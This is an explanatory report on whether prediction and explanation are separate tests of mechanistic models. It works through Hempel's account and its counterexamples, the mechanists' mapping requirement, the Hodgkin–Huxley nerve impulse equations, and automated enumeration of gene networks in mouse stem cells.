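# Explanation and prediction as separate tests of mechanistic models

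## What it means to predict a phenomenon and to explain it

A mechanistic model describes which parts of a system act on which others, and in what order, to produce an observed phenomenon, such as a nerve impulse, a cell's response to a drug or the growth of a tumour. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, describes the usual requirement that such a model represent the responsible system in a largely truthful way. This requirement concerns the system's inner workings, but most tests check only its outward behaviour. Researchers work out what the model implies for an experiment, run the experiment, and compare the result with the prediction.

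A model can match the data and still be wrong about the mechanism. It may include parts that don't exist or leave out parts that matter, and a rival model with different parts may fit the same data equally well. So matching the data and explaining the phenomenon seem to be separate achievements that need separate tests. Philosophers of science argued for decades over whether they are separate, and some biologists still judge models mainly by their predictions.

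### Cells, signals and drugs

Proteins are the large molecules that carry out most of a cell's functions. A kinase is a protein that attaches a phosphate group to another protein. This attachment, called phosphorylation, often switches the target on or off. The target may itself be a kinase, which can then phosphorylate another protein. A signalling pathway is a series of such steps that carries a signal through the cell, for example from a hormone at its surface to the genes in its nucleus. An inhibitor is a drug or other molecule that blocks a protein's activity. Researchers often test inhibitors on a cell line, a population of cells, frequently descended from a tumour, that keeps dividing in the laboratory.

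A perturbation is a deliberate change to a system, such as adding an inhibitor or switching off a gene. Researchers measure its effects, and a prediction is what a model implies those measurements will show. Concordance is the agreement between a model's predictions and the experimental results. Modellers often hold back some measurements while building a model and use them afterwards to test it. These held-out data matter because a model with enough adjustable parameters can reproduce almost any data used to build it.

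In a mechanistic model, an interaction is one causal step, such as "kinase A phosphorylates protein B". An explanatory path is an unbroken chain of interactions from the perturbation to the measured effect. Each interaction should come with evidence, meaning the experimental finding, database entry or passage of text offered in its support, and with provenance, the record of where the interaction and its evidence came from. Provenance lets other people check the claim and see when five database entries all go back to the same paper and so represent only one finding.

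### One drug, two chains

Suppose a drug blocks kinase A in a cell line, and phosphorylation of protein E then falls. Test-tube experiments have shown that A can phosphorylate two other kinases, B and C, each of which can phosphorylate E. One modeller proposes that the drug works through the chain A–B–E, and another proposes A–C–E.

Let *a* be the share of A's activity that remains under the drug, and let the phosphorylation of E in untreated cells be 100. In the simplest version of A–B–E, B's activity is proportional to A's, and E's phosphorylation is proportional to B's activity, so the model predicts 100 × *a*. The simplest version of A–C–E has C in place of B and makes the same prediction. For a dose that leaves a fifth of A's activity, both models predict 20. If the laboratory measures 23, both predictions are off by 3.

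A predictive score depends only on the predictions and the measurements. The two chains make identical predictions here, so they get identical scores under any scoring rule. Repeating the experiment makes the measurement more precise, but the scores stay equal. Holding data back does not separate them either. If the modellers fitted their models on seven doses of the drug and tested them on three others, the chains would pass or fail together. In terms of probability, data that are equally likely under both models do not change the odds between them. This is non-identifiability, meaning that the available data fit several mechanisms, or several sets of parameter values, equally well.

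Distinguishing the chains requires a perturbation between A and E, such as blocking B with an inhibitor that does not affect C, while leaving A alone. Phosphorylation of E should then fall if the signal runs through B and stay the same if it runs through C. The table also includes two models in which A acts through both kinases at once.

| Model | Block A | Block B | Block C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B–E only | E falls | E falls | no change |
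| A–C–E only | E falls | no change | E falls |
| Both routes, and their effects add up | E falls | E falls partway | E falls partway |
| Both routes, and either one is enough | E falls | no change | no change |

The column for blocking A is the same in every row, so scores on that experiment can't distinguish the models. Blocking B distinguishes the two simple chains, but not all four models. If E doesn't change, the result fits A–C–E but doesn't establish it, because E might also stay unchanged when C alone is blocked. The inhibitor has to be selective, because one that blocked both B and C would lower E in every row.

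The simpler experiment of measuring B and C while the drug blocks A can't show which kinase affects E if A phosphorylates both in these cells, because phosphorylation of both will fall equally reliably.

### Hempel's thesis and its counterexamples

The most influential account of explanation in the twentieth century allowed little difference between predicting a phenomenon and explaining it. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, treated an explanation as a deductive argument whose premises state particular conditions and general laws and whose conclusion describes the phenomenon. In their opening example, someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, and the column dips briefly before it climbs. The glass warms first and expands, which gives the mercury more room; then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands far more than glass does. The conditions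 (a glass tube, mercury, hot water) and the laws of heat together entail the dip and the climb. Hempel and Oppenheim considered an explanation sound only if the conclusion follows from the premises, the derivation needs the laws, and the premises are empirically testable and true.

They then observed that the same analysis applies to prediction, and that the difference between the two is "of a pragmatic character". An argument is an explanation if someone supplies the premises after the event has happened, and a prediction if the premises come first. An explanation is therefore not fully adequate unless someone who had its premises in time could have used them to predict the event. "The car overturned because a tyre blew out" falls short of this standard, because deriving the accident would take many more premises.

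There are good reasons to tie explanation to prediction in this way. An explanation that implies more than the fact it was meant to explain gives critics something to test. Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) gives the example of the lift pump, which could not raise water more than about 34 feet. Torricelli proposed that the weight of the air pressing on the water in the well pushes it up the pipe until the pressure of the water column balances that of the air. The same idea implied that mercury, about 14 times as heavy as water, would stand at roughly 34/14 feet, a little under two and a half, which Torricelli confirmed. It also implied that the column would shorten with altitude, which Pascal's brother-in-law confirmed by carrying a barometer up the Puy-de-Dôme.

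In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, Salmon divides the thesis into two claims: that every explanation of this deductive kind could have served as a prediction, and that every such prediction could serve as an explanation. He thinks the first is safe, since it amounts to saying that the conclusion of a valid argument follows from its premises. The famous counterexamples challenge the second, which Hempel himself left open in 1965.

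Sylvain Bromberger's counterexample to Hempel and Oppenheim's account of explanation is a flagpole. If the pole has height *h* and the sun stands at an angle θ above the horizon, then, because light travels in straight lines, the shadow has length *s* = *h* / tan θ. A 10-metre pole with the sun at 45 degrees casts a 10-metre shadow, and the derivation explains why the shadow is that long. But the equation can also be rearranged as *h* = *s* × tan θ, so someone who measures the shadow and the sun's angle can calculate the height of the pole. This second derivation satisfies all of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, yet hardly anyone would accept it as an explanation of the pole's height, because the pole causes the shadow, not the reverse.

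If it were a strict law that a storm follows every sharp drop in a barometer's reading, the drop would predict the storm perfectly but would not explain it, because changes in the atmosphere cause both. Salmon gives the similar example of sailors who, long before Newton, predicted the tides from the position and phase of the moon without knowing why the two were related.

The drug example could also include a variable that, like the barometer, predicts an outcome without causing it. If A–B–E is the true chain and A also phosphorylates C, then C's phosphorylation falls whenever E's does. A researcher could predict E from C very accurately, even though blocking C would not affect E. More observation of the undisturbed system will not always show which structure is correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, a chain in which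 Y acts on X and X acts on Z implies the same statistical relations as a structure in which X acts on both Y and Z. Distinguishing the two requires an intervention.

### The mechanists' answer

Since about 2000, a group of philosophers called the new mechanists have argued that an explanation needs a mechanism as well as a valid derivation. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes", and held that describing the mechanism for a phenomenon explains it. López-Rubio and Ratti, in *Data Science and Molecular Biology*, treat this as the received view of explanation in their field. On this account, the barometer does not explain the storm, because it takes no part in producing it.

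Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, calls a model phenomenal if it reproduces how a system's outputs depend on its inputs and reveals nothing of what happens in between. Ptolemy's astronomy told people where to look for the planets, with circles upon circles that correspond to nothing in the sky. Balmer's formula for the light that hydrogen emits is an even cleaner case:

λ = 3645.6 × *n*² / (*n*² − 4)

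For *n* = 3, Balmer's formula gives a wavelength of about 6,562 ångströms, that of the red line in hydrogen's spectrum, but it does not explain why there is a line there. Machine learning has recently produced a counterpart to Ptolemy's model of the planets. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained models on planetary orbits and then probed what the models had learned. The models predicted the paths accurately but had not learned Newtonian mechanics.

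Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, proposed a mapping requirement that excludes such models. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) quote it in full in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*. Under this requirement, a model explains only if its variables stand for real parts of the mechanism, or for what those parts do and how they fit together, and the dependencies between the variables match causal relations between the parts. Suppose again that the signal really runs through B. The model A–C–E meets the first condition, because C is a real protein in the cell. It fails the second, because E depends on C in the model but not in these cells.

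Craver also grades explanations by how far they have progressed, using a distinction he credits to his earlier paper with Machamer and Darden. A how-possibly model is a loosely constrained conjecture that certain parts, organised in a certain way, would produce the phenomenon, though scientists may not know whether those parts exist. A how-plausibly model is more or less consistent with what scientists know about the parts, their activities and their organisation. A how-actually model describes the parts and activities that in fact produce the phenomenon. Craver illustrates the difference between how-possibly and how-actually models with multiplication. Two sticks with logarithmic markings can multiply numbers very well, but most people don't multiply that way.

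Someone who knew only that the drug lowers E, and guessed that a kinase linked the two, would have a how-possibly model. The test-tube findings make both A–B–E and A–C–E how-plausibly models. Excellent evidence for the separate interactions can therefore still leave open which path operates in these cells. Only the experiments on B and C move one of the chains towards a how-actually model. Craver admits that no clear threshold marks when a model becomes how-actually, but he lists signs of this: several independent techniques detect the part, researchers can use it to change other things, and changing it changes the phenomenon. He also recommends studying a phenomenon under conditions that prevent it, alter it or never occur in nature, because two mechanisms that agree about normal behaviour often make different predictions there.

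Craver gives a practical reason to prefer an explanation even when a phenomenal model predicts well enough. Someone who knows the mechanism can say what would happen under changes that nobody has tried yet. His example of prediction without such knowledge is Daniel Povinelli's chimpanzees, which had to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a small trap in its floor. Three of the seven learned to push from the end farther from the peanut. They kept doing so after Povinelli turned the tube over, which left the trap harmlessly on top. Pushing from that end had predicted success until then, but they seem to have had no idea what the trap did.

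Not everyone accepts the mapping requirement as a general rule. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, argues that the mechanists' framework cannot accommodate a mathematical model that neuroscientists use to explain. She counts it as a minimal-model explanation, which works by showing why systems with different details behave alike. If she is right, the requirement is too strong as a rule for all of neuroscience. Her argument weakens it less for signalling pathways, where the question is usually which protein acts on which.

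### The case for judging a mechanism by its predictions

Many working biologists would find the distinction between predicting and explaining a little beside the point. Haggerty and Purvis (2017), in *Natural language processing*, hold that a model of a biological mechanism is "only as good as the quality of its predictions", and that models which keep predicting accurately probably reflect at least some aspect of reality. They object to vague phrases common in the literature, such as "MEK activates ERK" (MEK is a kinase, and ERK the kinase it phosphorylates), which may be true and still not let anyone predict what the system will do over the next few hours. Craver makes the same complaint from the side of explanation. He calls words like "activate" and "inhibit" filler terms, which can hide the fact that nobody knows what the activity is.

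Haggerty and Purvis were commenting on INDRA, a program by Benjamin Gyori and colleagues that turns sentences about molecules into equations that a computer can simulate. One of its tests concerned p53, a protein whose level rises and falls in waves after damage to a cell's DNA. Gyori's team took a published account of the network around p53, gave INDRA sentences such as "Active p53 activates Mdm2", and simulated the result. The model produced no waves until they added negative regulation by Mdm2 and Wip1. Biologists already knew about this regulation, but the diagram in the published account, which looked like an explanation of the waves, had omitted it for clarity.

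If the interactions in a model do not produce a result, they cannot account for it on their own. The predictive view is therefore right that a model that predicts a result wrongly also fails to explain it, however well documented its steps may be. López-Rubio and Ratti hold that in molecular biology a mechanistic model has to predict in order to explain. When chance plays a large part, however, an explanation may not predict the individual case. About a quarter of people with latent untreated syphilis develop paresis, a late form of the disease, so the best prediction for any one of them is that paresis will not develop. When it does, the untreated syphilis still explains it. The fair test of a model in such cases is whether it correctly predicts how often each outcome occurs.

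When a model fails, it is also hard to find the source of the error. The p53 simulation showed that something was wrong with the set of interactions as a whole, but people who knew the network had to work out that the listed steps were fine and that others were missing.

A correct prediction tells a modeller less than a failed one, because it supports every model that makes it, A–C–E as much as A–B–E. The evaluators of Big Mechanism, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, stated that concordance did not assess explanatory power. Predictions are most useful for comparing rival models. In another of the INDRA tests, researchers wrote out competing accounts of how melanoma cells escape a drug, a process in which the phosphorylation of ERK drops and then recovers. The simulations showed the recovery only when they included both feedback from ERK and the pairing-up of the protein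 BRAF. Comparing simulations in this way is better than arguing about diagrams, but it can only rank the mechanisms that somebody thought to write down.

Prediction is enough for some purposes. Zhao and colleagues, who write about computer simulations of societies, suggest that a model can be judged by its predictions alone wherever people can check them against what happens, but that mechanisms are necessary for interventions nobody has tried. A laboratory needs to choose between B and C if it plans to block B, but not if it only wants to know whether the drug lowers E in one cell line.

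López-Rubio and Ratti argue that prediction and explanation conflict in machine learning. Prediction improves as the data and the models grow, but a mechanism becomes harder to find because people can no longer follow how so many parts fit together. They examined 43 publications of The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large consortium that applied such methods to tumours, and concluded that models from this kind of biology will seldom explain in the mechanists' sense. Their argument assumes that an explanation has to be something people can understand, and they concede that a more liberal account of mechanisms might let very large models count as explanations.

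## The Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse

A nerve fibre, or axon, carries signals as impulses. When an impulse passes a point on the fibre, the voltage across the membrane there jumps by about a tenth of a volt and falls back within a few thousandths of a second. In *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction* (1952), Hodgkin and Huxley gave equations that predicted the shape and speed of this impulse in the giant axon of the squid. They warned that this success did not support the mechanism they had in mind when they wrote the equations. Over the following decades, other kinds of experiment revealed much of the real mechanism, so the 1952 picture can now be checked part by part.

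### Measurements at a fixed voltage

The fluid outside an axon is rich in sodium ions, and the fluid inside is rich in potassium ions. At rest the inside is electrically negative, and a depolarisation is a change that makes it less negative. In 1939 Hodgkin and Huxley found that the inside briefly becomes positive during an impulse. In *From overshoot to voltage clamp*, Huxley (2002) recalls that their 1945 paper offered four possible explanations, "all of which were wrong".

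A freely firing axon is hard to study because the voltage affects how easily ions cross the membrane, and the ions that cross change the voltage. In 1948 Hodgkin and Huxley began to break this loop with the voltage clamp, which the American biophysicist Kenneth Cole had developed. An electrode runs along the inside of the axon, and a circuit supplies whatever current will hold the voltage at a chosen value. Once the voltage is steady, that current matches the rate at which ions carry charge across the membrane at each moment.

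Hodgkin and Huxley separated the sodium current from the potassium current by replacing the sodium in the sea water with choline. They then calculated the membrane's conductance for each ion, a measure of how easily that ion gets through. After a depolarisation, the sodium conductance rose quickly and then fell, even though the clamp still held the voltage constant. The potassium conductance rose later and stayed high.

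### The equations

Hodgkin and Huxley treated a patch of membrane as an electrical circuit with four branches, whose currents add up to the total:

*I* = *C* d*V*/d*t* + GK *n*⁴ (*V* − VK) + GNa *m*³*h* (*V* − VNa) + GL (*V* − VL)

*V* is the departure of the voltage from its resting value, and *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge, so the first term is the current that charges or discharges the membrane. The other three terms are the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak of other ions, mainly chloride. GK and GNa are the membrane's maximum conductances for potassium and sodium, and VK, VNa and VL are the voltages at which each of the three currents is zero. The variables *n*, *m* and *h* run between 0 and 1 and set how much of the maximum conductance is available at a given moment.

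The fourth power of *n* comes from a peculiarity in the measurements. Potassium conductance starts to rise only after a delay when the clamp depolarises the axon, but it falls without any delay when the voltage returns to rest. A variable that moves steadily towards a new value can't reproduce the delay, but its fourth power can, because (1 − e⁻ᵗ)⁴ is nearly flat at first while e⁻⁴ᵗ drops at once. The variable itself follows a simple rule:

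d*n*/d*t* = αₙ (1 − *n*) − βₙ *n*

The rates αₙ and βₙ depend only on the voltage. To find them, the two men clamped axons at a series of voltages, twelve in the main experiment, from 6 to 109 millivolts (mV) of depolarisation. At each voltage the final conductance gave the value at which *n* settles, and the best-fitting curve gave the time it takes to get there. These two numbers fix both rates. They plotted the rates from several axons against voltage and drew simple formulas through the points. With depolarisations counted as negative and rates given per millisecond, these are:

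αₙ = 0.01 (*V* + 10) / (exp[(*V* + 10)/10] − 1) and βₙ = 0.125 exp(*V*/80)

At rest the rates are 0.058 and 0.125, so *n* settles at 0.058/(0.058 + 0.125), or 0.32. Its fourth power is 0.01, so the membrane has about 1% of its maximum potassium conductance. If the clamp depolarises the axon by 100 mV, the rates become 0.90 and 0.036, and *n* rises towards 0.96. The conductance reaches 10% of its maximum after half a millisecond, 25% after one millisecond and 55% after two, before levelling off at about 86%.

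The sodium variables *m* and *h* follow rules of the same form, each with its own rates. Depolarisation makes *m* rise quickly and *h* fall slowly, so *m*³*h* rises and then falls.

Hodgkin and Huxley offered a possible physical interpretation of these powers, in which a potassium ion can cross the membrane only where four similar charged particles have moved to a certain position. If *n* is the probability that any one of them is in position, *n*⁴ is the probability that all four are. Sodium would need three activating particles in position and a fourth, inactivating particle out of the way, which gives *m*³*h*.

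### Predictions without refitting

Hodgkin and Huxley fitted their equations to voltage-clamp measurements, which contained no impulses because an impulse cannot occur while the clamp holds the voltage still. They then tested the equations by letting *V* vary freely and comparing the calculated behaviour with recordings from unclamped axons. They did not change the fitted formulas for this test, and remarked that adjusting them would have been very hard anyway, because nobody could tell in advance how a change in one equation would alter the final result.

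For an impulse travelling along the fibre, the calculation also has to find the speed. They guessed a value for a constant *K* that depends only on the membrane and worked through the impulse in small time steps. If the guess was wrong, the calculated voltage ran off towards plus or minus infinity. Only one value, 10.47 per millisecond at 18.5 °C, brought it back to rest. The speed then follows from the radius *a* of the fibre, the electrical resistance *R* of its contents and the membrane capacity *C*:

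speed = √(*K* *a* / 2*RC*)

Hodgkin and Huxley had measured *a*, *R* and *C* on the fibre whose impulse they recorded, so they could compare the calculated speed with the measured speed.

| | Calculated | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the impulse | 18.8 m/s | 21.2 m/s |
| Smallest depolarisation that sets off an impulse, at about 6 °C | about 6 mV | about 8 mV |
| Peak conductance of the membrane (millimho per cm²) | 31 to 53, depending on conditions | about 40 |

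The calculated speed is about 11% too low, which is remarkably close for a number that nobody had fitted. The threshold result is less secure, because the calculated value would hardly have changed with temperature, but an earlier experiment at 23 °C, on a fibre stored for five hours, had given about 15 mV.

The equations also reproduced the refractory period, the short time after an impulse when the axon will not fire normally again. In the calculation, a 90 mV shock soon after an impulse produced hardly any response, and later shocks produced impulses increasingly close to full size, much as in a real axon. The model axon is refractory because *h* is still low, so little sodium can enter, and because the potassium conductance is still high, which holds the voltage down.

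Most of these comparisons show calculated and recorded curves one above the other, with no score for their agreement. The calculated impulse has visible errors, including a peak that is too sharp and a small hump on the way down. Hodgkin and Huxley traced the sharp peak to their potassium formula, which did not delay the rise in conductance enough. In support of this explanation, they calculated an impulse starting from an unusually low *n*, which lengthens the delay, and found that its peak was rounder and higher. They had no satisfactory explanation for another error, in which the calculated exchange of potassium ions between the inside and outside of the axon was too large.

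### Why the fit did not support the mechanism

After listing these results, Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they tentatively had in mind. They thought equations of a very different form would have described the clamp data equally well and would probably have predicted the impulse equally well.

Calculating an impulse requires only the sodium and potassium conductances at each moment, so any formula that gives the same conductances will produce the same impulse, whatever its author believes about particles. The neuroscientist Michael Mauk, whom Craver quotes, points out that lookup tables would probably have worked just as well. "Probably" is a sensible hedge because the clamp holds the voltage at a series of fixed values, while during an impulse the voltage changes continuously. Two formulas could therefore agree on every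 clamped curve and still give somewhat different impulses.

Hodgkin and Huxley noted that a fifth or sixth power of *n* might have matched the potassium delay better, but did not think the improvement was worth the extra complication. For sodium, they considered a single variable with a more complicated equation, which would have suited a different mechanism in which the activating particles change chemically after they move. They chose two variables because these were easier to apply to the data. Convenience was therefore a significant reason that their picture includes a separate blocking particle.

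Hodgkin and Huxley had also seen a wrong mechanism fit the data before. In 1949, with Bernard Katz, they proposed that a negatively charged carrier molecule transports sodium across the membrane. The relation between sodium current and voltage they calculated from this agreed reasonably with measurements taken 0.2 milliseconds after a depolarisation. But the carriers would have to move inwards before releasing any sodium, and negative charge moving inwards is an outward current. Once it was clear that the sodium current takes appreciable time to build up, the model required a large outward current first, and the recordings showed no such current.

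The data did constrain the mechanism in one respect. A depolarisation of 4 mV multiplied the sodium conductance by *e*, about 2.7. Because of thermal motion, it takes about 25 mV at room temperature to shift the distribution of a particle with a single charge by that factor. Whatever controls the sodium conductance must therefore behave as though it carried about 25/4, or roughly six, charges. This argument does not depend on the powers in the equations. Hodgkin and Huxley found it difficult to escape the conclusion that some charged component of the membrane moves.

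Movement of the charged membrane components that control sodium permeability would produce a current, but Hodgkin and Huxley had detected no such current separate from the sodium current. They concluded that these components must be sparse, with many sodium ions crossing at each active spot. Later experimenters could look for these components.

### Evidence for the parts

*The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* notes that the 1952 papers never mention ion channels, the proteins that let ions through the membrane. The idea gained acceptance slowly. In 1955 Hodgkin and Richard Keynes found that potassium ions do not cross the membrane independently, and proposed that they pass one after another through long pores. The 1952 calculation of ion exchange had assumed independence, which may account for part of the excess potassium exchange. According to the biophysicist Bertil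 Hille, whose recollections Craver cites, prominent scientists at meetings between 1965 and 1973 still asked anyone who used the word "channel" to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications.

In 1973 Clay Armstrong and Francisco Bezanilla recorded a small current that Hodgkin and Huxley had looked for but not found. This current, now called the gating current, comes from the movement of the charges that open the sodium channels. Armstrong and Bezanilla detected it by suppressing the much larger flow of ions through the membrane. A better fit to the shape of the impulse could not have provided this evidence for part of the mechanism.

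Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann then made it possible to record from single channels by developing the patch clamp, which uses a fine glass pipette to isolate a tiny area of membrane. In 1980 Fred Sigworth and Neher published recordings from single sodium channels. Each channel jumped at random between closed and open, so its current looked like a series of steps. But the sum of several hundred such recordings was a smooth curve like the sodium current of a whole cell. The smooth *m*³*h* of 1952 therefore describes the combined behavior of many channels rather than that of any one channel.

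Structural work gave the most detail. Roderick MacKinnon's group determined the structure of a potassium channel in 1998. Levy's *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* compares the later findings with the 1952 guesses. Four subunits of the potassium channel change shape when it opens, which matches the four particles behind *n*⁴. But the channel is a water-filled passage that twists open, and the subunits do not cross the membrane. A tethered ball of protein shuts off the flow by plugging the mouth of the channel, rather like the blocking particle of 1952.

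The sodium channel matches the equations less closely. Schaffner, in *Theories, Models, and Equations in Systems Biology*, reports that it is a single protein with four repeats of the same motif, whereas the equation has a cube. Even the agreement for potassium was partly luck, because someone inferring the number of subunits from the best-fitting power might have arrived at five or six. Craver calls such correspondences fortuitous, and on the evidence available in 1952 they were. The model's broader claims have held up better: sodium and potassium have separate routes, a voltage-driven movement of charge opens them, and a further process shuts off the flow of sodium.

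### Did the 1952 model explain the impulse?

Craver says that the equations do not explain the impulse. He compares them to Ptolemy's planetary models, because *n*, *m* and *h* reproduce how the conductances change without showing what changes them. He also thinks that an equation identifies causes only if someone adds a causal interpretation, which is the same difficulty as with the flagpole and its shadow. He grants that what physiologists already knew about ions and membranes gave them a sketch of an explanation, with gaps, and that the equations helped to constrain it. But he thinks that the impulse, modelled in 1952, was explained only when researchers discovered how the channels work. Some modellers agree. Hunt, Erdemir and colleagues (2018), in *The Spectrum of Mechanism-Oriented Models and Methods for Explanations of Biological Phenomena*, class the model as an "incomplete how-possibly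 story" and quote the 1952 warning in support.

Right after this warning, Hodgkin and Huxley complicated this reading by calling the changes in permeability "a sufficient explanation" of the phenomena they had calculated. They seem to have thought that the conductances explained the impulse but were themselves unexplained. Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement, that a model's variables stand for real parts or activities, leads to much the same division. In 1952 experimenters could measure and manipulate the sodium and potassium currents, but not anything that corresponded to *n*, *m* and *h*.

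The philosopher Marcel Weber defends the model more directly in *Causes without Mechanisms* (2008), arguing that neither the curve fitting nor the false assumptions about the mechanism affect its status as an explanation. He takes his criteria from James Woodward, for whom a relation can explain if it keeps holding under interventions on its variables (invariance), and if one relation in the system can change while the others stay the same (modularity). Replacing sodium with choline is an intervention of this kind, since it alters the sodium current but the potassium term still applies.

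Weber also thinks the model in a sense gets its explanatory force from the laws of physics. Craver (2008), in *Physical Law and Mechanistic Explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley Model*, rejects this and repeats that explanations are descriptions of mechanisms. He says Hodgkin and Huxley denied that their model was an explanation, even though it looks like a perfect case of deriving a phenomenon from laws, as Hempel required of explanations.

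The equations do fairly well on Craver's own practical test, which is whether someone can use a model to foresee the effects of untried changes. Hodgkin and Huxley inferred from them that if the resting voltage were 12 mV more negative, the dip after the impulse would disappear and the impulse would rise faster. Several of the effects they listed for this case were already known from frog nerve, though not from the squid. But the equations can't predict what a drug or mutation will do to the channels, because they don't connect the rates to the structure of a protein. Someone has to measure the new rates.

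Schaffner sees the missing molecular detail as an advantage. He quotes Hodgkin's remark in his Nobel lecture that "different mechanisms could lead to similar equations". Craver takes this as a reason not to call the model an explanation, but Schaffner thinks it shows that Hodgkin and Huxley had found a level of description that holds across a great variety of channels, which he calls an emergent simplification. Biologists can then extend the squid model to other cells by analogy, with different parameters. Schaffner's position depends on the channels sharing a common pattern, and later work on channels supports him on this point.

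I think Levy makes the most careful case for the model, because he separates the question of how a single gate opens from the question of how the states of many gates add up to an impulse. The others tend to conflate the two. The 1952 model barely addresses the first question, but he holds that it explains the second. That explanation requires only that the gates are discrete, open or shut independently, and do so with a probability that depends on voltage. On this view the missing structure is a deliberate abstraction, like leaving out the positions of individual molecules when explaining the pressure of a gas.

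Levy's account can be tested, and the 1980 recordings confirmed it before anyone knew the structure of a channel. Levy admits that Hodgkin and Huxley never stated it explicitly, but they did have some evidence for it. They had ruled out the carrier model and found that warming the axon speeds up the rise in conductance far more than it raises the maximum. In 1952, however, independent gates were still a hypothesis, so nobody could yet know that the model explained the impulse in Levy's sense.

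Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, maintains that the model is causal and that Craver misreads the 1952 paper. Singam and Saraswat, in *Is the Hodgkin-Huxley Model an Incomplete Explanation of the Action Potential?*, posted in December 2025, side with the mechanists. They hold that an explanation must provide the details needed to manipulate and control the phenomenon, and that the 1952 model lacks some of them. The model does lack some of these details, but the standard is hard to meet. Craver himself doubts that many mechanistic models are ideally complete, so incompleteness alone does not distinguish the 1952 equations from a modern account of the channels.

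## Gene networks in mouse stem cells that fit the same experiments

Hodgkin and Huxley suspected that quite different equations would have fitted the squid data equally well, but they had no way to list the alternatives. A computer can list them for much cruder models. Sara-Jane Dunn and colleagues did this in *Defining an essential transcription factor program for naïve pluripotency* (2014) for networks of the genes that keep mouse embryonic stem cells unspecialised. They kept every network that fitted the known experiments, and made a prediction only when all of those networks gave the same result.

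Embryonic stem cells come from the early embryo. In a dish they can keep dividing without specialising (self-renewal), and they can still turn into any cell type of the body (pluripotency). The "naïve" state is that of cells from before the embryo implants in the womb. Cells stay in this state if the medium contains the right signals, such as the protein LIF, an inhibitor of the Erk pathway and an inhibitor of the kinase GSK3. Transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on or off, control one another's genes. By 2014 biologists knew the main factors but not how they were connected, and there were billions of possibilities, according to Knies in *Theorem prover sheds new light on stem-cell behavior*.

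### From possible links to surviving networks

*A method to identify and analyze biological programs through automated reasoning* (Yordanov, Dunn and colleagues, 2016) describes the procedure, which runs in a program called RE:IN. The modeller picks genes and proteins whose loss or overactivity clearly affects the behaviour in question, and treats each as either on or off. The modeller then lists interactions between them, each with a direction and a sign (activation or repression). If several kinds of reliable evidence support an interaction, it is classed as definite and every network must include it. Interactions with weaker support are classed as possible, and a network may include or omit them.

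Each possible interaction doubles the number of candidate networks, so *k* possible interactions give 2 to the power *k* candidates. Ten give 1,024, and 20 give more than a million.

A wiring diagram does not determine how a gene responds when several regulators act on it together, so each gene also needs an update rule. RE:IN has 20 of these rules, which depend on whether none, some or all of a gene's activators and repressors are on. Under one rule a single activator is enough to switch the gene on, while another requires all of them. The network moves forward in steps, and in the stem-cell models every gene updates at every step.

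The experiments serve as constraints on the networks. Each constraint specifies a starting pattern of active genes, the signals present, any gene that the experimenters removed or forced on, and the pattern that the network must reach. It can also require the network to stay in that pattern. A network is kept only if it satisfies every constraint exactly.

In the drug example from the start of this report, suppose that A definitely activates B and C, but the links from B to E and from C to E may or may not exist. That gives four wirings. The wiring with both links splits into two models, because either kinase may be enough to turn E on, or E may need both. In the one known experiment, E is on in untreated cells and off when the drug blocks A.

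| Model | Block A (known: E off) | Block B | Block B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link to E | E cannot respond, so the model is ruled out | – | – |
| B to E only | E off | E off | E off |
| C to E only | E off | E on | E off |
| Both links, either kinase is enough | E off | E on | E off |
| Both links, E needs both kinases | E off | E off | E off |

Four models fit the experiments. They give different results for blocking B, so the method makes no prediction there, but the difference makes that experiment worth doing. In all four, E is off when B and C are blocked together, so the method predicts that result. If the laboratory then finds E off, the prediction was right, but the finding doesn't help show which kinase carries the signal, because the prediction didn't depend on choosing among the models.

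With five models, a person can fill in the table by hand. For larger sets, RE:IN uses Z3, a solver that software engineers use to prove programs correct. RE:IN represents each possible link, each choice of rule and the state of each gene at each step as an unknown, and the experiments as logical formulas about these unknowns. Z3 either finds values that satisfy all the formulas or proves that none exist. To test a prediction, the modeller adds its opposite as another formula. If no solution exists, the prediction holds in every surviving network, and there is no need to simulate them one by one. Similarly, if no solution exists once a link is removed, the link is required, meaning that every surviving network contains it.

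### How far experiments narrow the set

Yordanov and colleagues' demonstration has two signals, three genes and four possible links, which allow 16 wirings. Including the choice of update rules gives 3,888 models, of which 1,080 satisfy the experimental constraints. These 1,080 models use eight different wirings, which are all the wirings that contain one particular link. Fitting the experiments therefore requires that link but allows any combination of the other three.

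The cell cycle of budding yeast is a larger case. An earlier group had built a network of 12 regulators that reproduced the order of the phases. Yordanov and colleagues marked its interactions as possible instead of definite, which gave 2²⁹ candidate networks, or about 537 million. Only 4,480 of these, about one in 120,000, went through the phases in the right order and returned to the resting state. Eleven interactions appeared in every working network. The smallest working networks had 16 interactions. There were 12 networks of this size, each with a different set of five interactions added to the required 11.

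On a model of blood-cell development, RE:IN found the two smallest valid networks in about seven seconds, while simulating the candidates one after another had found none after five days.

The researchers listed a possible interaction between two genes if their activity levels rose and fell together closely enough across many samples. The simplest network that met all the constraints in the 2014 paper had 12 components, three input signals and 16 interactions. The full set of networks that met the constraints was 70% accurate in predicting responses to compound genetic perturbations, in which researchers alter several genes at once.

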